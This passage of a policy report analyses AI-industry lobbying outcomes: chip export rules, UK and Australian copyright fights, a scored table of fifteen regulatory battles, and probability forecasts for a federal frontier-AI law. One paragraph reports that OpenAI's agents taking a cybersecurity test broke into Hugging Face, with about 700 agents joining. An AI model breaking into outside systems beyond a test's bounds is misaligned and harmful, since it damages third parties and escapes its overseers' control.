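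Congress may now limit what the president can do for Nvidia. Lawmakers added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the next defence bill in July 2026, months before the scandal, and in September Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). After the first reports about Huang, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures that could be added to the bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export bills to the defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

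The main bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The government doesn't allow those sales now, so Nvidia would lose little immediately, but it would lose the chance to persuade Trump to change his mind, as he did on the H20 and H200. Congress has not passed the bill, and the president may have to bargain over it, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

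### Britain's consultation on copyright

In the chip fights, companies competed for the president's favour. The copyright fights took place more in public. Training an AI model usually involves copying large numbers of works, and in the UK a company that does this for commercial purposes generally needs the owner's permission. On 17 December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on changing that rule. It set out four options and said that it preferred option 3:

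| Option | What it would do | Share of online responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright, so that developers need a licence in all cases | 88% |
| 2 | Let developers train on any work they can lawfully access | 2% or less |
| 3 | Let developers train on works unless the owner opts out, with more disclosure | 3% |

The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses, according to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026). *A year on from UK Government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) reports that about 300 of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations that used the government's online form backed the government's preferred option.

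These figures do not measure British public opinion, and the 88% is better evidence of how well creative workers had organised. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* repeats the government's caution that many individual creators had responded, and adds that technology companies preferred options 3 and 2. A survey of a random sample might have found many people with no view on the subject.

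In March 2026 the UK government dropped its preference for option 3, one of the four options reviewed in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this was expected after a campaign by well-known names in the creative industries. Officials gave the state of the evidence as the reason. In the government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*, they wrote that the evidence was changing quickly, put no money value on any option and chose none. But the evidence was also thin in December 2024, when ministers preferred option 3. Ministers were trying to attract AI investment throughout, so the campaign is the likelier cause of the change.

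The creators' victory is incomplete. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, says all the options remain open, including the one ministers gave up. Ministers had also refused to require AI companies to disclose which works they had used, although the House of Lords voted for such a duty several times in 2025. Instead, they promised to publish the March report, which Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, calls part of a compromise in Parliament. For now the law is unchanged, which is option 0, the one only 7% chose.

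### Australia's refusal

Australia had a shorter version of the same argument. In July 2025 Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the Australian software company Atlassian, said copyright rules kept AI companies from training or hosting models in the country. In August the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government, proposed an exception for "text and data mining", which means copying works for a computer to analyse. The Tech Council of Australia, the Business Council of Australia and several global technology companies wanted such a change, according to Limelight's *Australian Government rules out Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception*. AdNews' *No AI-ppetite for copyright changes* reported that copyright owners called the proposal "theft".

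On 27 October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said on national radio that the government would "not be entertaining" an exception, according to Information Age's *Govt rules out AI copyright exemption for tech giants*. When a reporter asked why she had let the argument run for months, she replied that the government had made clear from the start that it would not weaken copyright, according to the transcript published by the Attorney-General's Department.

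Australian creators may have had less to do with their government's refusal of an AI copyright exception than their celebrations suggested. The ARIA (2025) statement from the Australian recording industry thanked Rowland for standing firm, and Complete Music Update's *Australian government blocks potential AI copyright exception* (2025) contrasted her decision with the UK, which was still considering an exception. The British government reversed its own stated position, which is stronger evidence of influence than the Australian government's rejection of somebody else's proposal. Australian creators may still have made the refusal easier. The rapper Adam Briggs had told a parliamentary inquiry in September that it would be "hard to get the genie back in the bottle", and Region (2025) concluded that the government had got the message.

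By the measure Dür and colleagues used for EU proposals, nobody in either country has won or lost yet, because the law has not changed. AI companies failed to get an exception and still face the legal risk they already had. The practical loss is even smaller for companies that train elsewhere. In November 2025, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, a High Court judge in London ruled that an AI model trained abroad was not itself an infringing copy. Under that ruling, a developer can train its model in the United States and offer it to British customers.

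Creators now want more than the existing law gives them. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* reports that Rowland asked an advisory group to work on licensing, and that the government planned talks on how artists would be paid and on cheaper ways to sue. If Australia makes AI companies pay for training, creators will have gained something new.

### What creators could do that consumer groups cannot

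Songwriters and publishers own work that AI companies want to use, which gives them three advantages over most campaigners. First, current law protects them, so a copyright exception would take something away from identifiable people. A consumer group that wants audits of hiring software, by contrast, has to persuade a legislature to create a new right. Second, copyright owners can sue. Authors who accused Anthropic of using pirated books won a $1.5 billion settlement in 2025. Third, they can sell licences, as several newspapers have to OpenAI. Licensing gives ministers an alternative to a free exception and gives some AI companies a reason to negotiate.

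They had also solved Olson's problem of getting members to pay for lobbying long before AI became an issue. Most songwriters earn little, but collecting societies such as Australia's APRA AMCOS collect their royalties and can use that income to pay for staff and lawyers. Someone rejected for a flat by an algorithm has no such body, and may never find out that an algorithm was involved.

Publishers and musicians could also reach the public without buying much advertising. On the last day of the British consultation, competing national newspapers carried the same front-page message against the government's plan. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released a near-silent album recorded in empty studios. Publishers had a stake in the dispute they were reporting on, so the amount of press coverage is a poor guide to how much the public cared.

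### Rival industries or public opinion

Polls in Britain and the United States have repeatedly found that most people want stricter rules for AI. An opinion that hardly varies from one subject to the next cannot explain why AI companies lost on copyright but won most of what they wanted in Colorado. The presence of a rival industry does vary:

| Fight | Organised industry against the companies | Who defended existing law | Result |
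|---|---|---|---|
| UK training exception, 2024 to 2026 | Publishers, musicians, artists | The rivals | Government dropped its plan |
| Australian training exception, 2025 | Music and publishing bodies | The rivals | Government refused it |
| US ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Musicians in part, with state officials and child-safety groups | The opponents | Senate removed it |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, against Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia kept it out of law |
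| Colorado's law on automated decisions, 2026 | None; consumer and civil rights groups | Those groups | Legislators replaced it with a lighter law |

The companies lost where they faced an organised industry that was defending existing law. Microsoft and Amazon had money and allies in the Senate, but they were asking for a change and lost to Nvidia. Colorado's consumer groups were defending an existing law without an industry beside them, and they lost most of that law. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on only five fights that were not randomly selected. The ban on state laws is a doubtful case, because Republican governors probably mattered more than musicians, although Tennessee's law protecting singers' voices helped turn Marsha Blackburn against the ban.

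The EU's code of practice is a partial exception. Authors and musicians were well organised there too, but they were still unhappy with its copyright chapter. However, the experts who wrote the code were only filling in details of an existing law, and the creators could not threaten to block the code in a vote.

Opposition from organised rivals therefore seems to predict losses for AI companies better than public opinion does, mainly when the rivals are resisting a change. Public opinion can still decide a fight without a rival industry if voters have the final say, as they did on data centres in November 2026. But few AI rules reach a ballot, and legislators have little reason to refuse a company's specific request because of an opinion that people rarely vote on.

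## Using the record to forecast safety regulation

The simplest way to forecast the outcome of the next AI safety bill is to count how earlier fights ended. The result depends on which fights the forecaster includes and how they score them.

### Fifteen fights in one table

The table covers 15 fights over binding rules that ended with somebody adopting, dropping or replacing a rule. It scores them from the point of view of Nvidia in the chip fights and of most large AI and technology companies in the others. The codes are:

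- **Against first draft:** whether the result was better or worse for the companies than the first text that contained the disputed rule or exemption. For SB 53 this is the July 2025 text, and for the EU's rules on general-purpose models it is Parliament's text of June 2023. "Unclear" means that officials published no draft or that nobody has compared the draft with the result.
- **Against no law:** whether the companies ended up better or worse off than if nobody had proposed the measure.
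- **Who moved it:** the people whose decision did most to settle the result.
- **Attention:** high if famous people from outside the technology industry, or politicians from most of a country, campaigned in public.
- **United:** "no" if a large AI, cloud or chip company, or its owner, publicly took the other side.

| Fight | Companies wanted | Against first draft | Against no law | Who moved it | Attention | United |
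|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | No law | Better | Same | Governor | High | No |
| California's SB 53 | No law, or lighter duties | Better | Worse | Legislators | Low | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A veto | Better | Worse | Governor | Low | Unclear |
| Colorado's two laws | Repeal, or lighter duties | Better | Worse | Governor and working group | Low | Yes |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | A veto | Unclear | Worse | Legislators and governor | Low | Unclear |
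| California's rules on automated decisions | Unclear | Unclear | Worse | Privacy agency | Low | Unclear |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | No binding rules | Better | Worse | Parliament and three governments | Low | Yes |
| EU amendment to the AI Act | Delay and lighter duties | Worse | Better | Commission, Parliament and governments | Low | Yes |
| US ban on state AI laws | The ban | Worse | Same | Republican governors and senators | High | No |
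| UK copyright exception | Freedom to train | Worse | Same | Ministers | High | Yes |
| Australian copyright exception | Freedom to train | Worse | Same | Attorney-general | High | Yes |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Withdrawal | Better | Same | Trump administration | Low | No |
| GAIN AI Act | No priority for US buyers | Better | Same | White House and congressional leaders | Low | No |
| H200 sales to China | Permission to sell | Unclear | Better | President | Low | No |
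| Limits on renting chips to Chinese firms | Unclear | Unclear | Worse | Treasury and National Security Council | Low | Unclear |

Compared with the first draft, the companies did better in seven of the 11 fights where a comparison is possible. Compared with no law, they did better in two of 15 fights, the same in six and worse in seven. The first count depends on which drafts are used. If the comparison instead starts from SB 53 as introduced and the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, both lighter on model developers than the final laws, two wins become losses and the companies win five of 11.

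Measured against the first draft, the companies won all seven fights in which they were resisting a new rule and lost all four in which they wanted to loosen or override existing rules. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. When a company's opponents write the first draft, it starts far from what the company wants, so almost any compromise counts as a win, whereas a draft that already suits the company can hardly get better, so almost any compromise counts as a loss. The pattern also fits the Washington studies' finding that defending existing policy is a large advantage, but we can't separate the two explanations using these 11 fights.

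The same problem affects the figures on attention. Companies won one of the four high-attention fights and six of the seven low-attention ones, but this may not show that publicity hurts them, because they were asking for a change in three of the four high-attention fights. Unity doesn't seem to have helped. Companies won two of five fights when united and four of five when divided, although two of those four were Nvidia's wins over other large companies.

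### A win rate and its error

A common way to estimate a rate from a few cases is Laplace's rule of succession. With k wins in n fights, the estimate is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimate adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record, so that a short run of wins doesn't produce a result of 100%. Seven wins in 11 fights therefore give 8/13, or 62%. The intervals below assume that every win rate was equally likely before any cases were seen.

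| Way of counting | Wins | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first draft, as coded above | 7 of 11 | 62% | 35% to 85% |
| Against the first published text of any kind | 5 of 11 | 46% | 21% to 72% |
| Against the first draft, with linked fights grouped | 4 of 7 | 56% | 24% to 84% |
| Against no law | 2 of 15 | 18% | 4% to 38% |

The grouped count treats SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as one fight, because SB 53 was a sequel to SB 1047 and New York copied much of California's text. It combines the two copyright fights and the two chip fights as well. Fights can also affect each other in less obvious ways. In Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a political consultant said the attempt to ban state laws had made it harder for national Democrats to speak against any AI regulation. Such opposition had hurt SB 1047 the year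 before, and nobody of similar standing had come out against the RAISE Act.

Even the widest interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes a random sample of fights, but these fights attracted reporters, lawyers and campaign groups. The estimates describe prominent fights at best, and we can infer little from them about the hundreds of bills that got no coverage.

### The bills that nobody reported

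Legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to a count by the trade association CCIA that Broadband Breakfast reported. Other counts give a similar share:

| Count | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, 2025 | 1,134 | 131 | 12% |
| MultiState, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| MultiState, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | 210 | 20 | 10% |

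The last count is lower because *The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, includes only bills likely to affect private companies. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* includes all AI-related bills. In the preemption debate, CCIA presents numbers like these as evidence of a patchwork, while the Consumer Federation of America (2025) stresses how few of the bills became law.

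About 1,000 bills therefore died in 2025, but not all of them count as industry wins. Most bills on any subject die. Committees run out of time, several legislators introduce versions of the same idea, a bill costs too much, or the sponsor only wanted to make a point. Companies also like some of the bills that pass. For instance, CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) approves of bills that set up study groups.

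By August 2025, CCIA's list of its own AI lobbying included 26 bills in 12 states, about 2% of the bills introduced that year. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out SB 53, and other trade associations were active elsewhere. But it is hard to believe that lobbyists killed most of 1,000 bills when one of the most active trade associations had commented on so few.

A death rate also exaggerates the effect of lobbying on the bills that companies do fight. Suppose companies opposed 300 of the 1,134 bills and 280 of those died, an apparent success rate of 93%. At the ordinary passage rate of 12%, about 265 of the 300 would have died anyway, so the lobbying stopped about 15. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because lobbying helped to keep the ordinary passage rate down.

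Some of the industry's hidden wins are in laws that passed. In 2025 New Hampshire legislators considered a chatbot bill that would have let people sue companies directly. The trade association CCIA says it worked with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors to remove that right, though it has reason to exaggerate its role.

The 12% is a reasonable starting forecast for a newly introduced state AI bill, but it is far too low for one that has reached the governor.

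### Forecasts made in advance

Few people published probabilities for how these fights would end, and most of those who did were part of small online crowds. They used sites such as Manifold, a prediction market with play money, and Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, which combine volunteers' estimates.

On 20 September 2024, nine days before Newsom's veto, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* listed a 26% chance that the bill would become law, alongside a 23% chance from Metaculus. A year later, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* attracted only about a dozen traders. The best-known individual forecast came from Dean Ball, a critic of a central AI regulator, who had recently left the White House. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he gave SB 53 a "roughly 75%" chance of becoming law by the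 end of September.

The table scores each forecast by its squared error. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | Manifold, September 2024: 26% | No | 0.07 |
| SB 1047 becomes law | Metaculus, September 2024: 23% | No | 0.05 |
| California passes an AI safety bill in 2025 | Manifold, June 2025: 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
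| California passes an AI safety bill in 2025 | Manifold, 13 September 2025: 52% | Yes | 0.23 |
| SB 53 becomes law by the end of September 2025 | Ball, about three weeks before: 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| RAISE Act becomes law before 7 February 2026 | Good Judgment Open, 2025: 59% | Yes | 0.17 |

The crowds did well on SB 1047, where a simple base rate would have failed badly. *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a forum discussion, noted that Newsom vetoed only about 15% of bills. A forecaster who relied on that figure would have given SB 1047 an 85% chance of being signed and scored 0.72. The same rule would have scored 0.02 on SB 53, better than Manifold or Ball. The difference was that SB 53's sponsor had built the bill around a report Newsom himself had commissioned, which made it much more likely to be signed than a bill written against his wishes.

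The good scores are based on very few forecasts, and some of those were unstable. The figure in Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* had jumped 28 points in one day, and the score would have been 0.47 a day earlier.

The most useful forecasts about the federal ban on state AI laws came from people who understood Senate procedure, though they wrongly expected the ban to fail a procedural test. In May 2025, law professor Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that the House text broke the Senate's rule on what a budget bill may contain. Obsolete reported that Senator John Cornyn and Vice President JD Vance expected the ban to fail that test even after Ted Cruz tied it to broadband money. But Hendrix (2025) reported in *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle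 in US Senate* that the Senate's parliamentarian let it through on 21 June. The Senate removed it ten days later for a different reason.

So the insiders were right that the ban would fail but wrong about why. This is common when a proposal has to pass several stages. A proposal with a 50% chance of surviving each of three stages would fail 88% of the time, so a pessimist would usually be right without knowing which stage would stop it. The House might also have stopped the ban. It passed the final budget bill by only 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy, and Marjorie Taylor Greene had promised to vote against any version that contained the ban.

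Good Judgment Open and Metaculus both ran questions on the ban. Both sites now show chances of 3% or less, but those figures date from after the vote, so they are not evidence that forecasters foresaw the result.

Nobody seems to have published a probability for the EU's delay, but several people said what they expected. On 6 June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the EU should consider postponing parts of the AI Act if standards were not ready, according to Dataconomy. A month later a Commission spokesman ruled out a pause. In August Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, expected no decision before September. The Commission proposed the delay in November, so Virkkunen's conditional remark was a better guide than the spokesman's denial.

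The last stage was less certain than it looks in hindsight. Talks between the EU institutions failed on 28 April 2026. The next day the compliance company Modulos called a delay likely but no longer certain in *Is the EU AI Act Delayed?* (2026), and told companies to plan for the original August deadline. Negotiators agreed nine days later. Modulos sells help with compliance, so it had a commercial reason to keep its customers preparing, but the advice was sound because there was no deal yet.

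### Sudden shocks

Forecasts based on past cases work badly after a disaster. Political scientists use "focusing event" to mean a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of officials and the public to a problem at the same time. Thomas Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that their effect depended heavily on whether an organised group of experts or campaigners was ready to use them. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

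It also helps if an agency already has the power to act. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed permanent inspectors at every plant and began calculating the probability of different accidents, as *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes. No US agency has comparable powers over AI developers.

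*Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits earlier scandals over biased or secretive algorithms with several changes in AI policy, including a US law on AI in job interviews. In more recent fights, scandals had the most effect when a rule was already moving toward adoption. Sexual deepfakes made with Grok led to a new EU ban within months because negotiators were already amending the AI Act. The Nvidia scandal probably sped up a chip rule that officials had nearly finished.

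The break-ins by OpenAI's agents are a harder test. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. As of early December, no government is known to have adopted a binding rule because of it. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The timing suggests a link, but the idea was older. In 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before release.

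California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, could matter sooner than any new statute. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a court agrees, developers would face legal consequences for weak safeguards, which SB 53 does not directly impose. Transformer noted in 2025 that the safety plans SB 53 requires companies to publish could help judges decide what counts as reasonable care. The case is only weeks old, so it has not changed any rules yet.

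### A forecast for the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier developers, will almost certainly expire on 3 January 2027. The question to forecast is whether Congress will pass a successor by 3 January 2029, when the next Congress ends. A successor here means any federal law that makes frontier developers publish safety plans and follow them.

The last three Congresses passed no such law. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next one will. A different method gives a similar answer. Gilens and Page found that when 80% of the public wanted a change, the US government made it within four years only 43% of the time. At a steady pace, that is about 25% in two years. Three Congresses are a tiny sample, and AI was a minor issue for the earliest, so the 20% needs adjusting.

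The adjustments are easiest to make in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The multipliers are based on judgement.

| Step | Multiply odds by | Odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Detailed House text with sponsors from both parties, a Senate draft, and Democratic control of Congress | 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| The 2026 incidents keep the subject in the news | 1.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
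| Dispute over state laws, and the need for Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority | 0.5 | 0.38 | 27% |

Metaculus forecasters have given similar figures for related questions. In July 2026, 820 people answering *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of either that year at 21%. In 2025 the site's forecasters put the chance of mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 at 35%. An executive order would also count for that question, so the figure should be higher than it would be for a statute alone.

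The dispute over state laws is the factor most worth watching. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned that it could prevent a needed federal law from passing. The Senate draft would override state laws, while the House sponsors have moved toward letting stricter ones stand. If a Republican reintroduces the House bill with that change and the White House does not object, the last multiplier should be about 1, which brings the chance to 43%. If Trump rejects any law that leaves stricter state rules in force, a multiplier of 0.2 is more realistic, and the chance falls to 13%. A deadly accident involving AI would raise every figure by an unknown amount.

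The probability on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% in March 2026, though the market had no more than 13 traders.

A forecast needs to cover whether a law will pass, whether it will be strong, whether it will start on time and whether it will be enforced. In the next table, each probability assumes that the answer to every question above it is yes.

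| Question | Evidence | Chance | Chance of every answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a law pass? | The steps above | 27% | 27% |
| Does it require outside audits? | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all lost such proposals, but audits are central to the House bill | 50% | 14% |
| Do its duties start on the date first set? | SB 53 and the EU's model rules did; Colorado's, New York's and the EU's high-risk rules did not | 43% | 6% |
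| Do officials bring a formal case within a year of the start? | Very little | 50% | 3% |

Laplace's rule gives 20% for the second question (none of three) and 43% for the third (two of five). The 50% for audits is higher because the sponsors kept audits in the bill through three versions. The last figure is close to a guess. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* gave a 63% chance of formal action against a frontier developer that year, but even a formal request for information would count. In Colorado, by contrast, a court order will probably keep the attorney general from enforcing the new law when it takes effect.

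A 27% chance of a law therefore becomes about a 3% chance of one that requires audits, starts on time and leads to a case within a year. So a company can lose the vote and still avoid most of what it feared. Forecasting sites mostly ask only whether a law will pass. Anyone who predicted in July 2025 that Newsom would sign SB 53 was right, but the bill required yearly audits at the time, and the version he signed did not.
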